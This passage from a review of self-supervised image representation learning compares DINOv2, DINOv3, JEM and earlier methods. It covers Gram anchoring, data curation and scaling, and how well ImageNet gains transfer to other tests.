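Supervised models have also improved little on ImageNet. In the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, three generations of very large supervised vision transformers score 89.0%, 89.3% and 89.5%. The last has 22 billion parameters, and all of them learned from a private collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images. The best weakly supervised models, Perception Encoder from Meta and SigLIP 2 from Google, score 89.3% and 89.1%. (The supervised scores come from a slightly different protocol, so tenths of a point between the groups mean little.)

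If some of the error can't be removed, the raw halving time of 18 years understates progress. DINOv2 was 2.2 points below the best supervised score of 89.5%, and DINOv3 is 1.1 points below it, so this gap halved in 2.3 years. Using 2.3 years as the halving time treats 89.5% as the highest possible accuracy, which is too generous because nobody has shown that a better model couldn't pass it. If we assume that 5%, 8% or 10% error can't be removed, the halving time is about 10, 6 or 3 years respectively.

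Label errors could explain such a floor. ImageNet gives every photograph one label, even if it shows a desk with a laptop and a mug, and some labels are wrong. On ImageNet-ReaL, which has reassessed labels, DINOv3's error is 9.6%, compared with 11.6% on the original labels, and the best supervised model still has an error of 9.1%. Faulty labels can explain the whole plateau only if many of the reassessed labels are also wrong.

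The choice of labels may explain some of the differences between models' ImageNet scores. Franca, a self-supervised model trained on open data, is 3.6 points behind DINOv3 on the original labels but only 1.2 points behind on the reassessed ones. Part of a high ImageNet score may come from reproducing the original annotators' habits.

### When did self-supervised features match supervised ones?

According to Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3 was the first self-supervised model with image classification results comparable to those of supervised and weakly supervised models. This claim is defensible if the comparison is with the strongest models of any kind. Under other comparisons, self-supervised models reached comparable results earlier.

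By 2020, self-supervised features outperformed supervised ones when transferred to other tasks. Zbontar and colleagues list results for object detection on Pascal VOC after fine-tuning, with an average precision of 53.5 for a supervised ResNet-50 and 57.4 for MoCo v2. With frozen features, SwAV was more accurate than the supervised network at recognising scenes (56.7% to 53.2%) and identifying species of plants and animals (48.6% to 46.7%).

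The difference was larger with few labels. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 1% of ImageNet's labels reached 25.4% accuracy. SimCLR's pretrained network reached 48.3% after fine-tuning on the same labels, and Barlow Twins reached 55.0% a year later.

With a probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels, ReLICv2 scored 77.1% on ImageNet in January 2022, passing the supervised ResNet-50's 76.5%. SimCLR had matched the supervised score two years earlier, but with a network four times as wide. In April 2023, DINOv2 matched or surpassed open versions of CLIP, a model that learns from captions, on a range of tasks.

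In 2025, DINOv3 came close to the strongest weakly supervised models. It is 0.7 to 0.9 points behind them on ImageNet and within 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-ReaL. The largest supervised model scores higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet-V2 (83.2% to 81.4%) but lower on ObjectNet (74.3% to 79.0%). On ordinary photographs, the best self-supervised features are nearly as good for classification as the best supervised ones.

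### Gram anchoring

DINOv3's larger advance was in features for individual parts of an image. Its developers traced the decline in segmentation performance during long training to the features of individual patches becoming more like the network's summary of the whole image. At 200,000 training steps, the features of a patch mainly resembled those of other patches on the same object, but by 600,000 steps they also resembled those of many unrelated patches.

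Gram anchoring, the term that they added to the loss, preserves the pattern of similarities between patches. For an image with P patches, let X be a table with one row of features per patch, every row scaled to length 1. The product X·Xᵀ, called a Gram matrix, is then a P × P table that holds the similarity of every patch to every other. The added loss is

loss = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

that is, the sum of squared differences between the current student's table (S) and the table from an earlier snapshot of the model (G), saved while the patch features were still good.

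If a patch of sky and a patch of heron have a similarity of 0.1 in the snapshot, and this has risen to 0.6 in the current model, the pair adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the loss each time it appears in the table. The model can reduce the loss by separating the two patches again, without returning to its old features. For example, if all the features rotate together, no similarity changes and the loss stays the same. The network can therefore keep improving at classification while the term keeps the similarities between patches close to those in the snapshot.

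The developers added the term only after a million training steps, and it repaired features that had already deteriorated. Segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000 steps. They then replaced the snapshot with a newer one every 10,000 steps. In a further refinement, they ran the snapshot on images at twice the resolution and shrank the resulting grid of features to the normal size, which smooths the features.

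In a test of these choices, the model without Gram anchoring scored 88.2% on ImageNet and 50.3 for segmentation on ADE20k, a collection of scenes with 150 categories. Gram anchoring at normal resolution changed these scores to 88.0% and 53.6, and the high-resolution version raised segmentation to 55.7 with ImageNet still at 88.0%. Segmentation therefore improved by 5.4 points while accuracy on ImageNet, the usual classification benchmark, fell by 0.2 points. Using a snapshot from 100,000 or 200,000 steps made little difference, but one from a million steps worsened results because its patch features had already degraded.

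### Dense tasks and retrieval

Siméoni and colleagues also compared frozen features on segmentation, depth estimation, tracking and retrieval, which means searching a collection for pictures of the same building or artwork. The last column gives the best weakly supervised model in each row.

| Task and dataset | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Best weakly supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 49.5 | 55.9 | 42.7 |
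| Segmentation, Cityscapes (street scenes) | 75.6 | 81.1 | 64.8 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.494 |
| Depth error, KITTI (lower is better) | 2.624 | 2.346 | 3.273 |
| Matching points across views, NAVI | 60.1 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| Tracking objects in video, DAVIS | 76.6 | 83.3 | 62.9 |
| Retrieval, Oxford landmarks | 58.2 | 60.7 | 32.7 |
| Retrieval, Met artworks | 44.6 | 55.4 | 29.5 |
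| Retrieval, AmsterTime (old and new street views) | 48.9 | 56.5 | 23.1 |

DINOv2 was already ahead of the weakly supervised models on all these tasks. Models trained on captions may do worse here because a caption such as "a heron at our lake" describes what is in a picture but gives little information about where the heron is in it or which lake it shows. The closest competing model in segmentation was AM-RADIO, which scored 53.0 on ADE20k. It learned by imitating several other models, including one trained on segmentation masks.

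These gains are harder to express as rates because nobody knows the highest achievable score. Depth errors are the easiest to convert, and they halve in about 9 years on NYUv2 and 14 on KITTI. In segmentation, the best complete systems score about 63 on ADE20k. A single linear layer scored 13.5 points below that with DINOv2's features and 7.1 points below with DINOv3's, so nearly half the gap closed in 2.3 years.

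Not every dense task improved steadily. In unsupervised object discovery, an algorithm has to locate an object from the features alone, and the score is the share of images in which it succeeds. On Pascal VOC 2007, the original DINO of 2021 scored 61.1%, the much larger DINOv2 scored 55.6%, and DINOv3 scored 66.1%, a gain of 5 points over the original in four years.

Even that gain depends on how the features are read out. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports object discovery results for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, using the keys inside the last layer instead of the final output. DINOv3 scored below DINOv2 in eight of nine comparisons. On the COCO photographs, the base version of DINOv3 scored 27.0%, against 40.4% for DINOv2. After a correction for patterns common to natural images, DINOv3 was ahead in all nine. The two sets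 of results don't contradict each other, because Siméoni and colleagues used the final output of the largest models and tuned the algorithm for each one. But they do show that DINOv3's advantage at this task is less general than it appears from the headline numbers.

Classification and dense tasks probably diverge because they depend on different parts of the training method. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained the same ViT-L on ImageNet many times, removing one component at a time. They tested the patch features by having the model match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the left wings of two birds.

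| Training method | Linear probe | Matching parts |
|---|---|---|
| Full DINOv2 loss | 80.6% | 42.5% |
| Without masked-patch prediction | 79.3% | 32.0% |
| Without masked-patch prediction or small crops | 72.6% | 31.2% |

Masked-patch prediction added 10.5 points to the matching score and little to classification, while the small crops added 6.7 points to classification and less than one to matching. Researchers who chose methods by ImageNet accuracy would thus have strong reason to keep the small crops but only weak reason to keep masked-patch prediction. These results come from short training runs on ImageNet alone, and Sunagad and colleagues note that masked-patch prediction may matter more with larger datasets.

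### The state of the art in 2026

JEM, the most prominent new model of 2026, competes mainly on dense tasks. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* and trained it at sizes from 300 million to 7 billion parameters. Several of these researchers had also worked on DINOv3.

In JEM, the student and the teacher receive overlapping crops, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output for every patch in the overlap. There is no separate loss for the whole image. One extra term keeps the outputs varied to prevent collapse. A second trains the student's features, after a learned transformation, to reproduce the similarities between patches in selected layers of the teacher. The second term resembles Gram anchoring, but it uses the current teacher instead of an old snapshot and applies throughout training instead of repairing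 damage at the end.

At 7 billion parameters, JEM outperforms DINOv3 at panoptic segmentation, which involves labeling every pixel and separating individual objects of the same class. JEM used a twelfth of the training data and none of DINOv3's later refinement stages. That is a substantial gain in data efficiency in 14 months, though JEM's own developers reported the result and it covers one kind of task. For classification, Seitzer and colleagues describe JEM only as competitive with the strongest models, so DINOv3's 88.4% remains the top ImageNet score more than a year after its release.

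## How much of the gain in image features came from better methods, and how much from scale and data?

The two series of ImageNet scores give a rough first estimate of how much came from methods and how much from scale and data. Between November 2019 and June 2020, the best ResNet-50 score rose by 14.7 points. The network stayed the same size, so the gain must have come from better training methods, perhaps helped by longer training. From June 2020 to August 2025, the best ResNet-50 score rose by only 1.8 points, while the best score at any size rose by 8.6. Most of the progress since 2020 therefore came with larger networks, and usually with more images too.

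Size already mattered in the earlier period, when making the network four times as wide (roughly sixteen times as many parameters) raised SimCLR from 69.3% to 76.5% and MoCo from 60.6% to 68.6%. Methods may have mattered more after 2020 than the ResNet-50 series suggests, because researchers developed most later methods on vision transformers. Properly separating the effects of method, scale and data requires changing one at a time.

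### Methods on the same backbone

Generative methods such as MAE reconstruct hidden content, while discriminative methods such as DINO and MoCo match or tell apart views of images. In a study of 26 models, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, Marks and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that generative methods did relatively well after fine-tuning and relatively badly under a linear probe. Researchers used to think this was because the two groups learn different kinds of features, but Marks and colleagues attribute it mostly to the backbone, because generative methods are newer and more often use vision transformers. All the vision transformers in the study, including the discriminative ones, scored higher after fine-tuning than their probe scores would predict.

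DINO and MoCo v3 provide the most direct evidence, since both were available with either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B backbone. Switching to the ViT moved both from below the predicted fine-tuning score to above it, which shows that a backbone can produce the pattern. But both methods are discriminative, so the comparison can't show how a generative method would behave on a ResNet-50. Marks and colleagues also used released checkpoints and did not equalise their training time.

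Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained their own models for *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*. Every run used a ViT-B image encoder, the Kinetics-700 collection of human action videos, and 80,000 training updates. Image methods received single frames, and video methods received eight-frame clips. Besides DINOv2 and MAE, they tested I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden image regions instead of their pixels, and a diffusion method, which learns to remove noise added to an image. They also tested video versions of MAE, JEPA and diffusion.

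| Method | ImageNet | Segmentation, ADE20k | Actions, SSV2 | Camera rotation, RE10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2% | 25.0 | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| I-JEPA | 48.3% | 14.3 | 48.4% | 39.0% |
| MAE | 42.7% | 10.2 | 47.8% | 86.2% |
| JEPA, video | 39.8% | 6.8 | 45.4% | 83.8% |
| Diffusion | 25.0% | 3.7 | 36.7% | 84.7% |
| MAE, video | 23.6% | 4.4 | 51.3% | 90.7% |
| Diffusion, video | 17.4% | 2.8 | 39.3% | 88.6% |

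DINOv2 came first and I-JEPA second on all six image tests. DINOv2 and MAE shared a backbone, so the backbone can't explain the gap of nearly 20 points between them on ImageNet. The choice of training method can therefore matter a great deal when everything else is equal. This doesn't contradict Marks and colleagues, whose result concerns the difference between two tests of the same model.

The ranking holds for small training budgets. Each run took 144 to 224 GPU-hours, while the original DINOv2 took about 22,000 on older chips. Short runs put MAE at a disadvantage because it learns slowly, and its accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. The gap would probably be smaller with full training. In 2021, MAE's best probe score was less than 6 points below that of iBOT, a forerunner of DINOv2, though their networks differed. Englert and Dubbelman also matched the number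 of updates but not the number of operations. This seems less serious than the short training, since the runs' GPU-hours differed by a factor of only about 1.6 at most.

The order changed on the video tests, where the video version of MAE did best on four of the five, including both measures of camera movement. Part of its advantage came from a module that the image methods lacked, which processes frames together. Without that module's pretrained weights, its score for recognising actions in SSV2 fell from 51.3% to 39.1%, well below DINOv2's, but its camera rotation score fell only to 84.4%.

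Combining methods helped less than choosing the right one. Adding MAE's loss to DINOv2's raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and segmentation scores by 0.4 to 0.7, gains that might not appear again if the runs were repeated. Adding video MAE instead raised camera rotation accuracy from 45.2% to 81.6% and left ImageNet accuracy about the same, at 62.7%.

### More images and larger networks

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues ran the first large test of scale, using the jigsaw and colourisation tasks. They trained on random subsets of 1, 10, 50 and 100 million photographs from the YFCC collection, then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the features. More images improved accuracy for both tasks, and the gain was larger with a ResNet-50 than with the smaller AlexNet. But the jigsaw gains levelled off in a pattern they call log-linear, so each further improvement took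 several times as many images.

The researchers suspected that the tasks were too easy. When they increased the number of possible shuffles in the jigsaw task from 100 to 10,000, the ResNet-50 gained 5 points and AlexNet gained 1.9. The harder task still helped the ResNet-50 when it was trained on 100 million images. Because the larger network gained more from the harder task, the effects of scale and method were already hard to separate in 2019.

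Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, repeated the exercise with the DINOv2 method and much larger models. They used the same recipe to train networks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters, called Web-DINO, on the same 2 billion web images. They also trained CLIP models of the same sizes on those images and their captions.

For their main test, they froze each image network, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B through a small adapter, and trained the adapter and the language model to answer questions about pictures from the image features. The average score over 16 benchmarks rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of Web-DINO's size, while CLIP's levelled off after 3 billion parameters. From 5 billion parameters, Web-DINO could beat CLIP. In a second series, they kept the size at 7 billion parameters and increased the number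 of images shown in training from 1 billion to 8 billion. Scores on most kinds of question stopped improving after 2 to 4 billion images, but scores on questions that required reading text and charts kept rising.

Increasing network size helped less on the older tests of classification, segmentation and depth estimation, where gains were modest. Networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone did not improve between 1 and 3 billion parameters, so size helped only when the training images were numerous and varied enough.

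Siméoni and colleagues later tested the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO alongside their own models. SPair, in the table below, tests whether the features match corresponding parts of different objects.

| Model | Parameters | Segmentation, ADE20k | Matching parts, SPair | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 49.5 | 56.1 | 0.372 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 42.7 | 32.2 | 0.466 |
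| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 55.9 | 58.7 | 0.309 |

Web-DINO uses DINOv2's method with more than six times the parameters, yet its features were worse than DINOv2's on all three tests. DINOv3, which is about the same size as Web-DINO, was better than both. This suggests that size contributed little to DINOv3's advantage on dense tasks, but the models also differ in their training images and resolution. Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO without DINOv2's high-resolution stage, which may have hurt its results. They report that Web-DINO beats DINOv2 on ADE20k in a version of the test that uses several image scales.

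DINOv3's training run is clearer evidence that scale can do harm. Siméoni and colleagues saw segmentation decline in long runs of networks larger than about 300 million parameters, and they used Gram anchoring to repair it. The problem did not appear when they trained smaller networks to imitate the finished 7-billion-parameter model, so they left Gram anchoring out. The value of Gram anchoring thus depends on scale, and someone who compared methods only on small networks or in short runs would have had little reason to adopt it.

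### Curation and the ImageNet photographs

A random sample of web images contains huge numbers of similar pictures and few of anything rare. Curation means selecting images to correct this. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and built their training set in three parts:

- Clustering: they grouped the images by their DINOv2 features, at five levels from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across the groups. This left 1.69 billion images.
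- Retrieval: they searched the pool for images similar to those in chosen datasets, to cover subjects that matter for common tasks.
- Public datasets: they added ImageNet-1k, the full ImageNet and a collection of street scenes.

They then trained the same model for 200,000 steps on the raw pool, on each kind of curated data alone, and on the full mixture.

| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ObjectNet | Species, iNaturalist | Retrieval, Paris landmarks |
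|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 80.1% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4% | 79.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% | 85.2 |
| Retrieval | 86.7% | 84.0% | 70.7% | 86.0% | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 87.0% | 85.9 |

Changing only the data raised the ImageNet probe score by 2.4 points, more than twice the difference between the final DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. It raised the species recognition score by 16.9 points. Much of the apparent progress in methods may therefore come from choosing better images, though curation is itself a method.

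Results also depend on how closely the training images resemble the test images. In the 2019 study, pretraining on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet worked as well for recognising objects as pretraining on 100 million YFCC photographs. For recognising scenes, 1 million YFCC photographs worked as well as the 14 million from ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the content of the photographs, since most ImageNet photographs centre on an object and most YFCC photographs show scenes.

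DINOv3 trained on ImageNet-1k images far more often than on its other images, which bears directly on its ImageNet score. Its main training phase had a million steps of 4,096 images each, and a tenth of those steps used only ImageNet-1k. The network therefore trained on each of the dataset's 1.28 million photographs about 320 times, or about 410 million presentations in total. It trained on each of the other images little more than twice on average.

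The table doesn't show how many points the extra training on ImageNet photographs added. The retrieval set scored 86.7% and the full mixture 87.2%, but the mixture also contains the clustered images and the other public datasets. A fair estimate would need a run on the full mixture without ImageNet. DINOv2's training data also resembled the classic benchmarks more closely than Web-DINO's did, according to Fan and colleagues. Web-DINO's images came from MetaCLIP, a curated collection made for training CLIP models, so Siméoni and colleagues are not quite right to describe the model as trained without curation.

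### A scaling law for repeated images

With a fixed training budget, a developer can show the network many images a few times or fewer images many times. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) compared these options on seven datasets: two of satellite images, two of driving scenes, one of video from head-mounted cameras, and two of ordinary photographs. They trained iBOT with a ViT-B on random subsets of each dataset and averaged the accuracy of the frozen features over several classification tasks.

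On the Maxar satellite images, training on fewer different images gave better results. After 200 million image presentations, a network trained on 0.75 million different images scored 92.2% with nearest neighbours, and one trained on all 51 million scored 89.1%. On ImageNet, by contrast, removing half the images lowered the score by about 4.6 points at 100 million presentations, although the half-size set gave a slightly higher score at 20 million. Satellite images are highly repetitive, so a small sample may lose little, while a small sample of ImageNet leaves out objects that appear in the tests.

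Curation by clustering evidently doesn't always help. On Maxar, at 50 million presentations, a random subset scored 92.0%, and a subset chosen with the clustering method that Siméoni and colleagues used scored 91.9%.

Barseghyan and colleagues then looked for a formula that predicts such results. Let C be the number of image presentations in millions, U the number of different images seen in millions, and R = C/U the average number of repetitions. The simplest law depends on C alone:

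score = L − A/C^α

Here L is the highest reachable score, and A and α set how quickly training approaches it. A second law, the data-constrained law, comes from work on language models. It replaces C with an effective number of images in which each further repetition counts for less:

score = L − A/E^β, where E = U × [1 + τ(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/τ))]

If τ is 10, endless repetition is equivalent to having at most 11 times the original images. If τ is very large, E is nearly equal to C and the law reduces to the first one. This happened on four of the seven datasets, where τ reached the researchers' limit of 1,000.

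Neither law can predict that a smaller set beats a larger one at the same budget. The density law adds a penalty that can:

score = L − A/C^α − D × [ln(1 + U)]^β × [ln(1 + R)]^γ

They fitted each law to runs of up to 50 million presentations and tested it on runs of up to 400 million. The table gives the average prediction error for the longer runs, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Compute only | Data-constrained | Density |
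|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Ego4D (head-mounted video) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Waymo (driving) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| nuPlan (driving) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| YFCC15M (photographs) | 1.29 | 1.32 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5.07 | 5.75 | 9.48 |

The density law made the best predictions on three datasets, by at most a quarter of a point, and did much worse on three others. It failed on ImageNet because the fit had set the exponent γ to its maximum of 5, which makes the predicted penalty grow from 3 points at 50 million presentations to 29 at 400 million. For training on all of ImageNet, the law with its published coefficients gives 65.0% at 50 million presentations and 67.2% at 100 million, close to the measured 65.3% and 67.4%. At 400 million it gives 55.2%, but the network scored 66.3%.

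On ImageNet, the density law had the smallest error of the three on the short runs and the largest on the long ones, a typical sign of overfitting. A simpler version, whose penalty depends on the number of different images but ignores repetition, predicted the long runs better on five of the seven datasets. When logistic regression replaced nearest neighbours as the test, the density law came first only on Ego4D. Each training run used a single random seed. The evidence that fewer images can be better is much stronger than the evidence for the formula, since on Maxar the finding held for three sizes of network and for both DINOv2 and iBOT.

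### Rates measured in compute

None of these studies measures how much the compute needed for self-supervised image features fell each year. Measuring this would require training old and new methods at several compute budgets and recording how much each needs to reach the same score. Englert and Dubbelman used only one budget. Fan and colleagues scaled up DINOv2, MAE and CLIP, but compared them by model size and number of images, not by the compute needed to reach a given score. JEM's twelvefold reduction in data relative to DINOv3 over 14 months is equivalent to about eightfold a year, but this figure is based on two models and one kind of task.

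A further difficulty is that the compute-equivalent gain can depend on the test used, as it does in the Maxar results. With logistic regression, the small subset needed 50 million presentations to reach 93.1% and the full set needed about 100 million, so choosing fewer images halved the compute. With nearest neighbours, the full set peaked at 90.2% and then declined, while the small subset passed that level after 20 million presentations and went on to reach 92.5%. More compute would not have let the full set match the subset in these runs, so the compute-equivalent gain on this test has no finite value.

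The closest available rates are the two given earlier for supervised image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, and the other estimate is a halving time of 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. Over the same seven years, halving every 9 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 650, while halving every 4 or 25 months would reduce it by a factor of about 2 million or 10, respectively. The two estimates are compatible mainly because the interval is so wide.

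Neither rate can safely be applied to self-supervised learning, because progress with a ResNet-50 slowed so sharply after June 2020 that no constant rate would describe it.

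## Do the gains on ImageNet hold up on other tests?

Large gains on ImageNet usually carry over to other photographs of everyday objects, but gains of a point or two often don't. On images or tasks that differ a lot from ImageNet, such as skin lesions or segmentation, even large gains can disappear. The rate of progress on ImageNet is therefore a limited guide to progress on other tests, especially after mid-2020, because most leading methods since then have scored within a few points of one another on a ResNet-50.

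Researchers check this by running a finished ImageNet classifier on new images of the same classes, or by transfer, which means training a new classifier on the network's features for a different task.

### Twelve methods on five variants of ImageNet

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* reports a test of the first kind. The "lottery" is the idea that a method can win by a small margin because one benchmark happens to suit it. The researchers took twelve published ResNet-50 networks, each pretrained with a different self-supervised method. They trained a linear classifier on ImageNet for each network and ran it unchanged on five variants of ImageNet. These are the results for the seven methods that did best on ImageNet itself:

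| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Rendition | Sketch | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 2.3% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 2.4% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 1.5% |
| VICReg | 73.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 1.6% |
| BYOL | 73.1% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 21.4% | 1.6% |
| OBoW | 72.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 3.3% |

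(The MoCo here is probably version 3, since the researchers cite its paper and the 2019 original scored only 60.6%.)

DINO leads on ImageNet but comes seventh of the twelve on Rendition, the set of paintings, cartoons and other stylised pictures. MoCo is third on ImageNet but first on Rendition, nearly 4 points ahead of BYOL. OBoW is seventh on ImageNet and first on Adversarial, although it gets almost every image in that set wrong.

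A rank correlation measures how far two tests agree on the order of the methods. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences between ImageNet and V2 add up to 22, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 132/1716, or 0.92. Between ImageNet and Rendition they add up to 114, which gives a correlation of 0.60. DINO and SwAV account for 72 of the 114, because each falls six places.

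Averaging over the variants doesn't settle which method is best. MoCo came first when the researchers weighted the average by the number of images, and OBoW came first when they used a geometric mean. The geometric mean depends on proportional differences, so OBoW benefits from scoring 3.3% on Adversarial, where MoCo scores 1.8%.

### Sampling error, tuning and lucky runs

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. The test images are a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For a true accuracy p and n test images, the typical size of this error is

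standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 75% on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most about 0.27 points, and probably less, because both networks are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. DINO's lead of 0.1 points over SwAV could therefore easily come from the choice of test images. A lead of a full point is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to have arisen that way.

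V2 has only 10,000 images, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Barlow Twins, VICReg, BYOL and OBoW rank in a different order on V2 than on ImageNet, but their V2 scores differ by only 0.2 points. The only other changes in rank are among three methods near the bottom, which are within 0.6 points of one another. All the disagreement between ImageNet and V2 could be noise. Noise can't explain the disagreement between ImageNet and Rendition, where MoCo is 5.5 points ahead of DINO and each score has a standard error of less than a quarter of a point.

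A lead larger than the sampling error may still not come from a better method, because the formula covers only the choice of test photographs. Training results also depend on chance, such as the random starting values of a network's parameters. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary, but researchers seldom do this because it is so expensive.

A second problem is that tuning can inflate the reported score. ImageNet's official test set isn't publicly available, so researchers use the validation set of 50,000 images both to choose their settings and to report their final score. If the accuracy of equally good versions of a method varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 versions will score about 0.9 points above the average. An equally good rival method trained only once will then look almost a point worse. The best of the 20 networks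 may really be more accurate than the others, but that doesn't show that the method itself is better.

This also limits the lottery study, which includes only one network per method. Its MoCo network led on Rendition, but another MoCo run might do worse.

### Transfer to other tasks

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) reports a test of the second kind, which compared 13 self-supervised networks and one supervised network on 40 tasks. All were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The tasks included recognising aircraft, flowers, food and pets, both with many labels and with a few per class, as well as detecting objects, segmenting scenes and estimating which way surfaces face.

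ImageNet accuracy predicted recognition with many labels very well. It was less reliable for recognition with few labels, and even less reliable for detection and dense tasks. For segmentation, the ranking of the methods was essentially unrelated to their ranking on ImageNet. PCL-v1 had the best segmentation score, 29.8, although it reached only 61.5% on ImageNet and did poorly at recognition.

The correlation was also absent for ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. A classifier had to tell five types of lesion apart after seeing 20 labelled examples of each, so guessing would score 20%. The original MoCo did best, with 53.8%. SwAV scored 47.1%, although it was nearly 15 points ahead of MoCo on ImageNet. The 95% confidence intervals are about half a point either way, so chance in the choice of examples can't explain the gap.

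In 2021, a larger study by Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues, *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, ran 735 experiments with 30 networks and 20 tasks, keeping every network frozen. ImageNet accuracy correlated with performance on similar tasks, such as naming the type of scene in a photograph. For other kinds of task, the correlation was weaker and sometimes negative. It was most negative for structural tasks that concern the whole image, such as counting objects or estimating how the camera moved between two frames.

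The negative correlations may overstate the problem. The 30 networks differed in training images as well as methods, and some learned from indoor scenes or video frames instead of ImageNet. Kotar and colleagues checked whether this mattered on four tasks, and on each one the best network had trained on images similar to those in the test. A network trained on indoor scenes can do badly on ImageNet and well at indoor depth estimation, which lowers the correlation even if the training method makes no difference.

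A fairer comparison is between MoCo v2 and SwAV, which the researchers trained on the same five sets of images. SwAV scores higher on ImageNet and was generally better at classification, but MoCo v2 was better at most tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, an advantage that ImageNet scores alone would not show.

Both groups also compared self-supervised networks with supervised ones. Kotar and colleagues found that the best self-supervised network beat the supervised one on all but three of the 20 tasks: two versions of ImageNet and a test of cat and dog breeds. But this comparison favours self-supervised networks, because it uses the best of many of them and only one supervised network. In the tests by Ericsson and colleagues, the supervised network did best on eight of ten familiar datasets with only 20 labelled images per class.

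Marks and colleagues found that how well each ImageNet test predicts the order of methods on other data also depends on how that data differs from ImageNet. When the new datasets had different classes, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet predicted nearest-neighbour accuracy on them with a rank correlation of 0.96, while full fine-tuning on ImageNet predicted it with a correlation of only 0.62. All the tests were less reliable when the classes stayed the same and the style changed, for example from photographs to sketches. This fits the lottery study, where Rendition and Sketch changed the order most.

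### Fine-grained classes

Marks and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed no more on tests with fine distinctions between classes than on tests with coarse ones. But the ranking can stay the same even when all the methods fall far behind supervised training.

In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2022), Cole, Yang and colleagues measured this gap. They trained ResNet-50s with SimCLR on a million images from each of four datasets, fitted a linear classifier with all the available labels, and compared the results with supervised ResNet-50s trained from scratch. The satellite scores are average precision, and the others are accuracy.

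| Dataset | Classes | SimCLR | Supervised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 50.1% | 53.9% | 3.8 points |
| GLC20 (satellite and similar images) | 16 | 76.9% | 82.6% | 5.7 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 64.4% | 74.1% | 9.7 points |
| iNat21 (plants and animals) | 10,000 | 49.3% | 79.1% | 29.8 points |

The gap on iNat21 species is three times as large as the gap on ImageNet. The supervised network had an advantage on iNat21 because it learned from all 2.7 million images. But SimCLR's score rose only from 47.7% to 49.3% when its training set grew from half a million images to a million, so the extra images probably explain little of the gap. BYOL, a newer method, narrowed the gap to about 25 points.

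To see where the errors came from, Cole and colleagues merged the species labels into broader and broader groups without retraining the networks. The two networks were about equally good at telling kingdoms apart, but the gap between them widened steadily as the groups narrowed to species. They suggest that contrastive learning does little to make a network learn subtle features. Two random photographs usually differ in many obvious ways, so the network can tell them apart without using details such as the shape of a leaf.

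They also considered whether SimCLR's random colour changes might erase clues that identify a species. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because a similar but smaller decline appeared on ImageNet, and SimCLR's developers chose the colour changes for that dataset.

The source of the training images mattered too. A SimCLR network pretrained on ImageNet scored 37.3% on iNat21, 12 points less than one pretrained on iNat21 itself. For satellite images the gap was 5.3 points. Cole and colleagues also found that halving the resolution of the training images lowered SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet by about 15 points, far more than it lowered a supervised network's. That could be a handicap in fields where sharp images are hard to get.

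### Medical, satellite and other practical images

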